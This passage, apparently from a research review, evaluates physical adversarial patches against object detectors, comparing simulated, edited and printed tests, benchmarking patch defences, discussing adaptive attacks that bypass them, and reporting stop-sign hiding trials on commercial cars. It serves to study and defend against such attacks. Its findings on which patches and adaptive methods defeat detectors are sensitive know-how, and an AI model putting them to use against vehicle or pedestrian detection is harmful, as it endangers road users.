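Attacks on vehicles reduced the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, while attacks on people reduced it by less than 20%. Some vehicle attacks, including ACTIVE, had an attack success rate above 70%, while others stayed below 20%. ACTIVE was also one of the more damaging patterns on the printed model car that Lou and colleagues photographed, so the simulated and physical results agree for at least that pattern.

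Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks did better because their designers planned for three-dimensional objects, whereas most attacks on people use flat patches. But designers of vehicle attacks have also mostly worked in driving simulators, which probably gives their patterns an advantage in this test over patches that were computed on photographs of real people and have to work on computer-generated pedestrians.

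The attacks also did worse than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues attribute this to newer detectors and a wider range of conditions. The simulator's materials and lighting could also have weakened the attacks, in which case the patterns might work better on a real street. A low attack success rate in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe.

### Rebuilding a real scene

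Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, try to combine a simulator's control with the appearance of a real place. They start with photographs of an object and its surroundings, taken from many positions with no patch present. A program uses these to build a model out of blobs by 3D Gaussian splatting, as Lou and colleagues did for cars. It can then show the scene from new positions.

An existing attack method computes a patch on one picture, called the anchor view. The patch then has to go into the three-dimensional model, but many arrangements of coloured blobs would match that one picture. For example, a layer of blobs floating 10 cm in front of a stop sign could look perfect from the anchor view but would appear to slide off the sign as soon as the camera moved.

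To prevent this, the program keeps the blobs that already form the sign's surface and changes only their colour and opacity. These blobs are usually too coarse to reproduce the pattern, so it adds many small ones. It fits a plane to the front surface of the sign and places each new blob where a line of sight from the camera meets the plane. The new blobs can change colour, opacity and size, but they can move only a short distance. The program then adjusts everything to reduce a weighted sum of five errors:

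- mismatch with the patch in the anchor view
- changes outside the patch in the anchor view
- changes outside the patch in other views
- stray opacity outside the patch in other views
- distance of the new blobs from the surface.

The other views only keep the rest of the scene unchanged, so they need no photographs of a patched sign. A tester can therefore try a new patch without printing it.

The purpose is to measure the patch's operational envelope, which Yuan and Zhang define as:

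envelope = {θ in Θ such that S(θ) = 1}

θ is one set of viewing conditions, Θ is the full range under study, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each θ has nine numbers. Three give the direction the camera points, three give its position relative to the object, and three describe the zoom and the horizontal and vertical shift of the image.

An envelope contains information that a single success rate loses. Suppose two patches each hide a sign at 10 of 20 positions along an approach, one at the 10 furthest and the other at the 10 nearest. Both have a hiding ASR of 50%, but the first delays detection until the car is close, while the second allows early detection and then hides the sign as the car gets closer.

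### How well do rebuilt scenes match photographs?

Yuan and Zhang checked their method on seven objects, each in its own scene: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed the patch, attached it to the object and took about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the rebuilt scene from there. For comparison, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a rendering of the clean scene.

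The model under attack was an image classifier. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the share of images that the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Rebuilt scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
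| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
| All images | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The paper's main result is that rebuilt scenes agree with photographs by 99.30%, compared with 93.54% for pasting. Each figure is 100% minus the gap between the overall success rates in the last row, so it does not show how often the outcomes matched on individual images. If a printed patch succeeded only in one half of the images and its rendered copy only in the other half, agreement would be 100% even though the outcomes differed on every image.

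Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the overall rates, which makes both methods look more accurate than they are. With the eight groups in the table weighted equally, the average gap is about 6 percentage points for rebuilt scenes and 19 for pasting, so rebuilding is still clearly better.

Pasting was least reliable in close views from 45° or more, where it predicted success in 60% of images but the printed patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch keeps too much of its front-facing appearance, which a real patch loses when seen from the side. The steep angle cannot fully explain the failure, because at 1–3 m the printed patch did best at these same angles. The images in the two distance groups may mostly show different objects.

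Pasting also underestimated the attack in several groups, including all views from 3 m or more. Testers therefore cannot assume that a pasted patch shows the worst case.

At 3 m or more, the rebuilt scenes overestimated the attack by 15 to 17 points and were less accurate than pasting. Yuan and Zhang think this is because the object covers fewer pixels, so small errors in the model or the camera's position matter more. They limit their main conclusions to shorter distances. This is a serious restriction for road tests, since a car has to detect a stop sign from much further away than 3 m.

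### What the rebuilt scenes show

The larger experiment used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of photographs taken around everyday objects, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The detectors were YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Yuan and Zhang varied each of the nine viewing conditions over 91 values and rendered three noisy versions at each value, making 2,457 views per scene.

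Attack gain is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it, which separates the patch's effect from ordinary misses. If a detector misses a sign with the patch in 70% of views and the same sign without it in 25%, the gain is 45 percentage points.

In the CO3D scenes, attacks generally worked best near the anchor view and weakened as the camera moved away or to the side. Rolling the camera had little effect, because the patch kept its size and shape in the picture. Attacks that hid objects from detectors worked over a wider range of views than attacks that had to produce a chosen label. The two detectors had different weak spots, so an envelope measured on one does not apply to the other. Larger patches were stronger but failed in the same kinds of view.

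In the Waymo scenes, the hiding gain fell faster and less evenly. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, and the anchor view is already oblique. Moving the camera in one direction, but not the other, turns the sign further from it or pushes the sign towards the edge of the picture. A tester who measures only one side and assumes the other mirrors it could therefore miss part of the envelope.

The experiment changed one condition at a time from the anchor view, so it did not test combinations, such as a sign that is both further away and more oblique. Testing every combination of only five values for each condition would take almost two million views per scene. The Waymo results also depend on signs that appear small in the picture, and the method was least accurate for such signs in the printed test. If the same error affects detectors, the hiding gains measured at longer range are probably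 too high.

Patches computed without EOT had almost no effect away from the anchor view. A penalty for unprintable colours barely changed the envelope, but this result has little bearing on printed patches because the patches tested were only rendered.

AdvScene covers only fixed, flat patches in mostly static scenes, which excludes clothing that folds and most vehicle wraps. It also leaves out changes in lighting, shadows, weather, motion blur, reflections and camera-specific image processing. A scene rebuilt from photographs taken on a cloudy morning therefore cannot show how the same patch performs in low sun.

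### Light on paper and on screen

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested some of these missing effects directly in *Breaking the Illusion*. They set up one indoor scene with objects such as a cup, a spoon and a tennis racket, and added a printed patch designed to stop YOLOv3 from detecting the objects without covering them. They then pasted the same patch into a photograph of the scene and tried to reproduce each physical change digitally.

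| Change | Printed patch | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|
| Larger patch | More effective | More effective, and stronger overall |
| Tilt or turn away from the camera | Worked up to about 40° | Worked up to about 40°, with a stronger effect |
| Rotation within the picture | Failed beyond about 20° | Failed beyond about 20° |
| Brighter light | Failed when bright areas became pure white | Worked at every level |
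| Coloured light | Failed under blue to violet light | Changed only slightly |

Editing overstated the patch's strength but otherwise reproduced the effects of size and rotation fairly well. It missed the effects of light. In brighter light, the detector did as well with the printed patch as with no patch. The camera's exposure was fixed, so a camera that adjusts automatically might capture more of the pattern. The room was also dim, at 4 to 61 lux, so the experiment does not show what would happen in daylight.

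Schack and colleagues report a gap of up to 64% between digital and real-world tests. The figure comes from one comparison under coloured light, in which the detector's average AP over all classes was 40% in the real photograph and 14% in the closest digital copy. They made the copy with a small neural network that chose the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, but they had only 23 images to train it on, so a better imitation might close some of the gap.

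They also tested smaller patches on individual objects, with YOLOv5 as the detector. A patch facing the camera lowered the detector's confidence in the tennis racket from 0.92 to 0.13. Tilting the patch by 30° raised confidence to 0.60 in one direction and 0.77 in the other. For the cup, tilting the patch one way restored some confidence, but tilting it the other way left the cup undetected.

Changing the light bulb can reverse a result. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) tried to hide a vase from an object detector behind small printed patches on a sheet of Plexiglas. With the vase 25 cm behind the sheet, the detector found it in 30 of 500 frames under a halogen bulb but in all 500 under an LED. A plain white square hid it in every frame under the halogen bulb. Averaged over all the conditions, the white square was more effective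 than one of the three computed patches. The 500 frames show an unchanging scene, so they amount to little more than one trial per condition.

### When the best digital patch does worse outdoors

Du and colleagues compared two ways of hiding a car from a YOLOv3 detector that sees it from above: a patch on the roof and three printed strips on the ground around the car. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital experiments but took their outdoor figures from the earlier study. The table shows how much of the detector's original objectness score remained in a side street, so lower is better for the attacker. The outdoor figures are for parked cars in sunlight.

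| Patch | Pasted, Du and colleagues | Pasted, Woo and Lee | Outdoors, grey car | Outdoors, white car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 29% | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| Around the car | 19% | 14% | 43% | 75% |

The roof patch worked about as well outdoors as in edited images, but the strips lost much of their effect. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which is easy to control in an edited image but not on a street. A tester who used the digital scores to choose which design to print would have picked the strips, which were weaker than the patch outdoors.

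The result is tentative because the direct outdoor comparison covers only two cars. The digital ranking also depends on the measure. In Woo and Lee's experiments, the roof patch cut AP from 56% to 6.0%, slightly more than the strips, which cut it to 7.5%. A large fall in the objectness score does not always mean that the detector misses more cars.

Adding artificial rain, fog and snow while computing the patches gave a similarly mixed result. Woo and Lee conclude that it made the attacks weaker, and the objectness scores support this. Yet the detector's AP was lower with the weather-trained patches, in both clear images and those with artificial weather, which suggests stronger attacks. Du and colleagues did not print these patches, so their outdoor trial cannot show whether the added weather helped.

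Tests on edited images also gave the wrong result for location. In the edited images, the roof patch worked better in a car park, where it left 12% of the objectness score, than in the side street, where it left 29%. Outdoors, the patch worked better in the street for both cars tested in sunlight at the two sites. The remaining score was 25% in the street and 51% in the car park for the grey car, and 29% and 75% for the white one. Distance may partly explain this, because the camera was on a drone at 60 m in the car park but at 40 m in the street. CSET's *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that patches were far harder to use successfully in a desert than in earlier tests.

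## How well do defences work against printed patches, and against attackers who know them?

Designers usually test their own defences, each with different patches, detectors and settings, so published scores are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to compute 94 patches, then pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs to make 94,000 images. Most of the patches are hiding attacks, with a copy placed on every person in the picture. In the main test, the attacker knows the detector's internals but does not account for the defence.

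### The ranking on edited images

The table covers the nine defences that remove patches. Mean AP is the average over the 11 detectors under hiding attacks, and worst AP is the lowest score for any pairing of detector and attack. Clean AP is measured on photographs without patches. Zmask checks for unusually strong activity inside the network.

| Defence | Mean AP | Worst AP | Clean AP | Time per image |
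|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 93% | – |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% | 89% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76% | 41% | 91% | About 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% | 93% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 72% | 30% | 87% | 0.83 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 63% | 27% | 93% | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 61% | 21% | 93% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 59% | 19% | 88% | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 57% | 6% | 91% | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56% | 12% | 87% | 12 s |

The top three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, have means within 0.6 percentage points of each other, but their worst scores differ more. NutNet never fell below 56%, while PAD dropped to 41% on one detector. The worst score matters more to anyone relying on the system, because an attacker can choose the pattern.

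The ranking also changes from one detector to another. NAPGuard had the highest mean AP on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. On YOLOv7, the newest of the 11, mean AP under attack fell from 65% with no defence to 64% with NutNet and 57% with DIFFender. A vendor therefore cannot pick a defence from the overall ranking without testing it on the detector in its product.

In *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, NutNet's designers reported a loss of only 0.4% on clean images, but Zheng and colleagues measured a loss of 3.3 points on average and 8.4 points on YOLOv7. The two teams used different detectors and photographs, and possibly different versions of NutNet.

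LGS may have placed fourth partly because Zheng and colleagues changed the method. According to the supplement, they replaced its darkening step with the filling they used for other defences, because most current patches are too smooth for the original step to remove. The score therefore reflects how well LGS locates patches more than how well the published method works.

A system running at 30 frames per second has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and none of the nine defences in the benchmark was that fast. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.6 m while SAC processes one image, 1 m with NutNet and over 400 m with PAD. These times depend heavily on the code and hardware. LGS took 0.83 seconds per image in the benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the NutNet paper's finding that it slowed a detector by less than 10%.

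The benchmark covers appearing attacks in much less depth. Its supplement gives results for one pattern, computed on YOLOv2, that makes detectors see a person who isn't there. A low AP is good here, because every detection is false. PAD and NutNet cut AP from 35% to zero and NAPGuard cut it to 1%, but SAC only reduced it to 18% and Ad-YOLO left it at 35%.

### Why an accurate mask is not enough

NAPGuard's masks are the most accurate, but NutNet protects the detectors slightly better. The results for AdvPatch, the early person-hiding attack by Thys and colleagues, show that mask accuracy and protection are only loosely connected. Without a defence, AP under this attack was 34%.

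| Defence | Overlap of mask and patch (IoU) | AP for people |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 65% | 74% |
| NutNet | 21% | 72% |
| PAD | 21% | 68% |
| SAC | 21% | 52% |
| Ad-YOLO | 18% | 57% |
| DIFFender | 8% | 52% |

The masks from NutNet, PAD and SAC have almost the same overlap with the patch, but average precision (AP) differs by up to 20 points between the three defences. Similar overlaps can come from opposite errors, because SAC tends to draw small masks that leave some of the pattern visible, while PAD tends to cover the patch and part of the background. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by the AP of the attacked object.

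A rough mask can work because a patch loses much of its effect when part of it is covered. The NutNet paper tested YOLOv2 with randomly chosen parts of AdvPatch covered. AP was 22% with none of the patch covered, 72% with half covered and 78% with 90% covered. Random covering breaks up shapes all over the patch, so a mask that covers only the left half may be less effective.

Even a perfect mask cannot recover the part of the person that the patch covers. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* compared AdvPatch with a plain grey square of the same size. Without a patch, AP was 85%. The first column gives the patch's height as a share of the diagonal of the person's bounding box.

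| Patch height | AdvPatch, no defence | AdvPatch with NutNet | Plain grey square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 76% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 66% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 34% | 33% |

NutNet does almost as well as any defence that blanks the patch could, but with the largest patch the AP is still only 34%. This fits the benchmark's finding that defences locate large patches more easily but protect the detector less well against them. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can therefore gain by printing a bigger patch.

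### The printed trial

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro at 3, 6 and 9 m, at angles from −90° to 90° and at five light levels. They ran the defences on the resulting 540 frames.

The attack weakened with distance. AP rose from 60% at the short end of the range to 85% at 9 m. Detectors normally find distant people less reliably, so the rise probably means the patches became less effective.

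Defended detectors scored worst within 30° of head-on, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles. This is a problem for a car or a doorway camera, which sees many people and signs from roughly the front. The flat patch was most dangerous where the camera saw it best. A defence can still help most at these angles. If it raised AP from 20% to 50% head-on and from 85% to 90% at 60° (invented figures), its benefit would be six times as large head-on. At 90° a flat patch is edge-on and shows no pattern, so frames near the ends of the range barely test a defence. If the frames were spread evenly, two thirds of them came from the easier angles, and averaging over all of them would overstate how well every defence works near head-on.

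Brighter light weakened the attack and improved the defences in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, but poor light generally weakened the patterns in the printed trials by Huang and colleagues and by Lou and colleagues. The trials used different cameras and patterns. Zheng and colleagues also number their light levels from 1 to 5 without giving lux values, so their dimmest setting could be brighter than another team's "poor light".

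Another possible explanation is that the detector misses some people in dim light even without a patch, which would make the attack look stronger than it was. This can't be checked from the 540 frames, because they all show adversarial patches and include no matching pictures of people without one.

For most defences, results on edited images predicted results on printed patches fairly well. The main exception was PAD, which ranked second on edited images but fell behind many of the others on printed patches because it often erased people as well as the patches.

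A likely reason is that printing weakens PAD's image-quality cue, which seems to be the stronger of its two cues. In the PAD paper, Jing and colleagues tested the cues separately on edited images, and image quality alone did better than mutual information alone on four of five patches. They suggest that changing the balance between the cues would help against printed attacks, but someone would have to test that on new photographs.

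### What 540 frames can and cannot show

Neither the paper nor its supplement states how many frames each combination of distance, angle and light received, or whether the team filmed every combination. The total settles part of the question. It works out at 18 frames per patch. Even with just three angle ranges of 60° each, filming every patch once in every combination would take:

3 distances × 3 angle ranges × 5 light levels × 30 patches = 1,350 frames

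So each patch cannot have been tested under every combination of conditions. At best, different patches were tested under different combinations, with 12 frames per combination. If a defended detector found the person in all 12, its true detection rate under those conditions could still be as low as about 78%.

The sample is better suited to showing broad trends than small differences. If the frames were divided evenly, there were 180 at each distance. For a detection rate of 60%, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way if all the frames were independent, and about 18 points if only the 30 patches were. AP is not a simple detection rate, so these margins are only a guide. A rise of 25 points with distance is probably real, but a gap of 3 points between two defences could easily be chance.

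An uneven design could also mix up the effects of different conditions. If the team took most of its bright pictures at 9 m, for example, some of the apparent benefit of bright light would come from distance. The trial also shows little about how a defence performs when conditions combine, such as in what would be the worst case on these trends, a head-on patch at 3 m in dim light.

Using only one phone also limits the result. Phones process pictures heavily, and a car or security camera may handle contrast, noise and exposure quite differently.

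### Printed tests by the defences' designers

*I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* tests NutNet against five printed patches, each filmed for more than 40 seconds while the camera and object moved relative to each other. YOLOv2 ran on the recordings with and without the defence, and the paper's table gives the attack success rate (ASR) per frame.

| Printed patch | Aim | Without NutNet | With NutNet |
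|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | Hide a person | 83.0% | 0.7% |
| Natural-looking patch | Hide a person | 39.0% | 1.0% |
| PAPatch, which need not be on the person | Hide everything in view | 74.9% | 0.3% |
| False stop sign | Appear | 96.3% | 0% |
| False person | Appear | 98.7% | 5.6% |

For PAPatch, the team counted only whether the person was hidden. The results are much better than those on edited images might suggest, but they come from one video per patch and are not broken down by distance, angle or light. The last figure, 5.6%, is still about 67 frames in a 40-second video, or more than two seconds of detecting a person who is not there. A car might ignore those frames if they were scattered but brake if they were consecutive.

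NutNet's failures on the APRICOT photographs came mainly in low light. Its designers considered these failures acceptable because the patches had largely stopped working in such light. However, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks were stronger in dimmer light, so a tester should check the detector's output in low light before accepting that argument.

Jing and colleagues filmed nine printed patches in five indoor and outdoor scenes and selected 1,100 photographs in which the attacks were relatively successful. PAD did better than Jedi and SAC, and SAC's curve matched the undefended detector's. Selecting successful attacks is a reasonable way to test whether a defence can undo them, but the scores do not estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary use. The result is compatible with PAD's poor performance in the benchmark's printed trial, because Jing and colleagues compared PAD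 with only two of the other defences.

In a test on APRICOT, Jedi failed to locate the patches, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell anyway because Jedi resized the image. A tester who looked only at the ASR would have wrongly credited the patch-finding step with the improvement.

*DIFFender* (2023) tested an image classifier on ten kinds of object with printed stickers, and varied the view in a more controlled way. The defence raised accuracy from 29% to 81% head-on, from 42% to 78% with the object turned by 30°, and from 36% to 74% when the distance varied. Each figure comes from 256 frames. DIFFender had the lowest mean in the detector benchmark, but the two results are hard to compare because Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild part of the defence, and because a classifier does not have to find the object first.

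### Attackers who know the defence

These tests used only existing printed patterns. They are useful for checking whether the defence would stop patterns that people have already published, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would stop a new pattern computed by an attacker who has studied the defence.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) proposes a defence that adds protective patches to the image. It assumes a worst-case attacker, who has the code and data for both the detector and the defence, as well as the protective patches prepared in advance. The paper argues that a defender cannot know which attack will come, so a defence has to withstand both unknown attacks and attacks designed to defeat it.

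Researchers often don't test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Zheng and colleagues examined ten defences and found that only five of the original papers discussed such attacks. They repeated the attacks from those five papers (SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet) and designed new ones for the other five defences. All of their tests were digital.

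Their overall conclusion is that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, though some held up better than others.

| Defence | Result under adaptive attack | Explanation by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | Largely unaffected | The attack cannot easily calculate its way through PAD's large segmentation model |
| DIFFender | Less affected than NutNet | Its randomness makes the attack harder to compute |
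| Jedi, Zmask | Relatively robust | Removing the features they look for also weakens the patch |
| LGS | More easily bypassed | A patch can be smooth and still work |
| SAC | Easily bypassed | Patch segmenters are open to the same kind of attack as detectors |

The reason given for Jedi and Zmask being "relatively robust" to adaptive attacks is the most encouraging kind, because it forces a trade-off on the attacker. If a patch needs high entropy to fool the detector, lowering its entropy to escape Jedi also makes it less effective. But Jedi and Zmask were near the bottom of the main ranking, with worst scores of 19% and 6%. Ordinary patches already defeat them, so an adaptive attack can't make their results much worse. Relative robustness is therefore not a reason to recommend a defence unless the AP that remains under attack is also reported.

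SAC also does poorly against ordinary patches. In a separate test in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, they cut the AP of YOLOv3 with SAC to between 46% and 48%, and an adaptive attack cut it to 44%. The paper presents the 44% result as evidence that SAC cannot resist adaptive attacks, but knowing about the defence gained the attacker only a few points.

### When a failed attack looks like a strong defence

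Most white-box attacks rely on gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change the scores. If a defence blocks that information, the attack may fail even though a successful pattern exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned about this in a 2018 paper on defences against adversarial examples, *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*. Zheng and colleagues cite it in their definition of an adaptive attack.

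A threshold is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a defence erases any part of the image where the rebuilding error is above 0.08, and the error on a patch is 0.12. A small change lowers it to 0.119. The defence still erases the patch and the detector's output stays exactly the same, so the attacker's program detects no effect and doesn't go on to make the hundred similar changes that might have brought the error below 0.08. An attacker can get round this by using a smooth approximation of the threshold or searching without gradients.

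This warning makes PAD's result hard to interpret, because Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the difficulty of optimising through the segmentation model. They also tried patches constrained to match their surroundings in content and image quality. The constraint may have weakened the patches, and the attack's failure does not rule out a better one. DIFFender's randomness raises a similar doubt, because an attacker with more computing time could average over many random runs, much as EOT averages over many views.

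NutNet also has a step that blocks gradients, where it turns the errors of its image-rebuilding network into a mask. *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* gave the attacker full knowledge of that network, but its adaptive attack had to leave out the mask and add a penalty for rebuilding errors instead. The paper's table gives the AP for people with YOLOv3.

| Patch | No defence | With NutNet |
|---|---|---|
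| None | 96% | 95% |
| Ordinary AdvPatch | 21% | 84% |
| Adaptive, small penalty | 43% | 77% |
| Adaptive, large penalty | 63% | 81% |

The more a patch tried to evade NutNet, the less it fooled the detector. The team measured this conflict directly throughout the attack and found that changes that helped to fool the detector tended to increase the rebuilding error, while changes that reduced the error weakened the patch. This is better evidence than most defences have.

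But the results for the other two detectors suggest that the adaptive attack was not as strong as it could have been. With NutNet in place, the ordinary patch left an AP of 78.0% on YOLOv2 and 82.9% on YOLOv4. The adaptive patches did slightly worse, leaving 78.6% or more on YOLOv2 and 84.9% or more on YOLOv4. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary patch, so an adaptive attack that does worse has failed to find the best pattern. Wu and colleagues found something similar with AdROD, where patches computed on more detectors did worse than patches computed on two.

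### But does the attacker know the defence?

A vendor might reply that this is too pessimistic. Outsiders seldom know which defence a camera uses, let alone its settings, and most people who want to hide from a detector would probably print a pattern they found online. A test with published patches represents these attackers fairly well, and a defence that stops those patches is worth having even if an expert could beat it.

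The reply reasonably describes the typical attacker, but relying on it has several problems. One is that an attacker may not need to know the defence to adapt to it. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only a detector's scores. It searches for a good position, adjusts the pixels without gradients and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. In the paper's own test, it suppressed the detection in 77.5% of cases. "Adaptive" in the title refers to the patch's size and position. The attack computes a separate patch for each image, so the result does not show that one print would work from many views. Still, if someone ran such a search on a complete product, the scores would already include the effect of the defence, so the search would adapt to it even if the attacker did not know what it was. The attacker would need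 access to the scores, which few products display, although a buyer might obtain them by taking the device apart.

Attackers can also defeat a defence by accident, because smooth, natural-looking and very large patches each get past some defences.

Finally, several of the defences in the benchmark have public code, and a working pattern is easy to share. A safety claim is therefore weak if it depends on attackers not learning how the defence works during the whole life of a car or camera. Safety claims should give more weight to the adaptive result and treat the fixed-patch result as a measure of protection against casual attackers.

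### Has anyone printed an adaptive patch?

The printed tests of NutNet, PAD and DIFFender used existing attack methods, and none of the three papers describes printing a pattern computed against its defence. The same is true of the benchmark's printed trial and of the spectral filter's outfit videos. Work on attacks often leaves out defences. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, for example, varies distance and angle systematically but tests undefended detectors.

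The closest match is *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), whose full title places the result in the physical world. It bears directly on the weakness, also noted in *PBCAT*, that most defences target patches, the simplest kind of printed attack. However, one set of clothes could beat several defences without being tailored to any of them, because a defence that erases an all-over pattern also erases the wearer.

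No trial appears to have printed patterns computed against a particular defence and filmed them over a planned range of distances, angles and light levels. Existing results do not show whether printing would favour the attacker or the defender. An adaptive patch has to fool the detector, evade the defence and still work after being printed and filmed. Each requirement limits the pattern further, which should help the defender. But printing can also remove cues that a defence relies on, as it probably did with PAD, so the attacker might have less to evade with a printed patch than with one edited into an image.

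## What have trials with moving vehicles and deployed cameras shown?

In most trials with printed objects, researchers choose the detector and can read every score it outputs. They have somewhat less control in live trials, where the camera is on a moving vehicle or the detector is inside a commercial product that shows only its final decision. Few live trials exist, and nobody outside the manufacturer knows which defences, if any, the commercial products run.

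### Three published attacks on four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* describes the largest trial on commercial cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them towards signs on an empty rooftop car park. One car recognises stop signs, two recognise 25 mph speed limit signs and one recognises both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The team tried three published hiding attacks on each pair, using one version of each attack computed on the detector YOLOv5 and one computed on Faster R-CNN, for a total of 30 combinations.

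One of the attacks came from Eykholt and colleagues, and another from Zhao, Zhu and colleagues. The third, FTE, had already fooled one commercial car in its designers' own test. None of the three teams had released code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better, so poor copies probably don't explain the results on the cars.

Each run started about 50 m from the sign, too far away for the car to detect it, and the car drove at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which meant at any time before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. The team made three runs for each combination and three with each plain sign, which the cars displayed every time.

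| Attack | Transfer ASR in the original paper | Hiding ASR on the cars, per run | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 10% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao, Zhu and colleagues | 46.1% | 10% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 6.67% | 2 of 30 |

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 never did. Both successful attacks targeted stop signs and fooled the same car, the one that recognises both kinds of sign. FTE had the best published transfer rate but never worked in these trials, so the published rates did not even predict which attack would work best.

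Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination. An attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%, and one that succeeds in all three could have a rate as low as 37%. The 28 attacks that failed every run are more informative together. If each had worked even 5% of the time, the chance of all 84 runs failing would be about 1%, assuming that the runs were independent. Runs made minutes apart with the same car and sign probably weren't independent, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

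The researchers say they stopped at three runs per sign because testing one car already took over two hours. They had to circle back to the start for every run and swap signs for every new pattern. They estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the sunlight would change completely.

The trial ran only on sunny afternoons from 1 to 4 pm, which kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. This made the combinations comparable, but it covered a tiny part of the range of light a car meets in use. A road at night can be at 80 lux. Light doubles about eight and a half times between 80 and 30,000 lux, and the trial covered about a quarter of one doubling. It included no cloud, dusk, rain or headlights. Headlights could matter a lot, because road signs reflect them back towards the driver and ordinary printed stickers do not. A patch could therefore look much darker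 at night than the sign around it.

The low speed probably helped the cars detect the sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph but under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so its camera captures about six times as many frames at the lower speed. Spatial memorisation may also partly explain the attacks' low success rate, although no attack worked on the one car without it.

### A defended detector on a private road

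Wu and colleagues, who developed AdROD, appear to be the only team to have tested a known defence on footage from a vehicle approaching a patched sign. They attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m away. Without a defence, the patch's per-frame success rate at hiding the sign from the detector depended strongly on distance.

| Distance | Hiding ASR, undefended |
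|---|---|
| 20–12 m | 0% |
| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

Wu and colleagues explain that the camera cannot capture enough of the pattern beyond 12 m. The patch is less effective within 4 m because few of the views used to compute it were that close.

AdROD-I, which runs its ensemble on every frame, cut the average ASR to 2.5%. AdROD-II, which starts the ensemble only after a tracked object vanishes, cut it to 5.8%. A detector trained on patched stop signs did about as well, while one trained on patched people did much worse. In outdoor tests with Faster R-CNN as the underlying detector, AdROD-I cut the ASR from 64% to about 9%.

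These averages include the stretch from 20 to 12 m, 42% of the approach, where no attack succeeded. If the frames were spread evenly over the distance, AdROD-II's 5.8% corresponds to about 10% over the part where the patch worked. AdROD-II also had ideal conditions, because it could track the sign before the patch took effect. Wu and colleagues report neither the light level nor the number of approaches, so the result may come from a single drive in good weather.

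### Why did the defence do worse in a third-party test?

AdROD's other live test was part of a vehicle security challenge run by a third party. Wu and colleagues computed two new SysAdv patches for the challenge, one at an image size of 640 × 640 pixels and the other at 1280 × 1280. The vehicle travelled at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera recording ten frames per second, and the team received the recordings afterwards.

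| Patch computed at | Undefended | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 640 | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| 1280 × 1280 | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |

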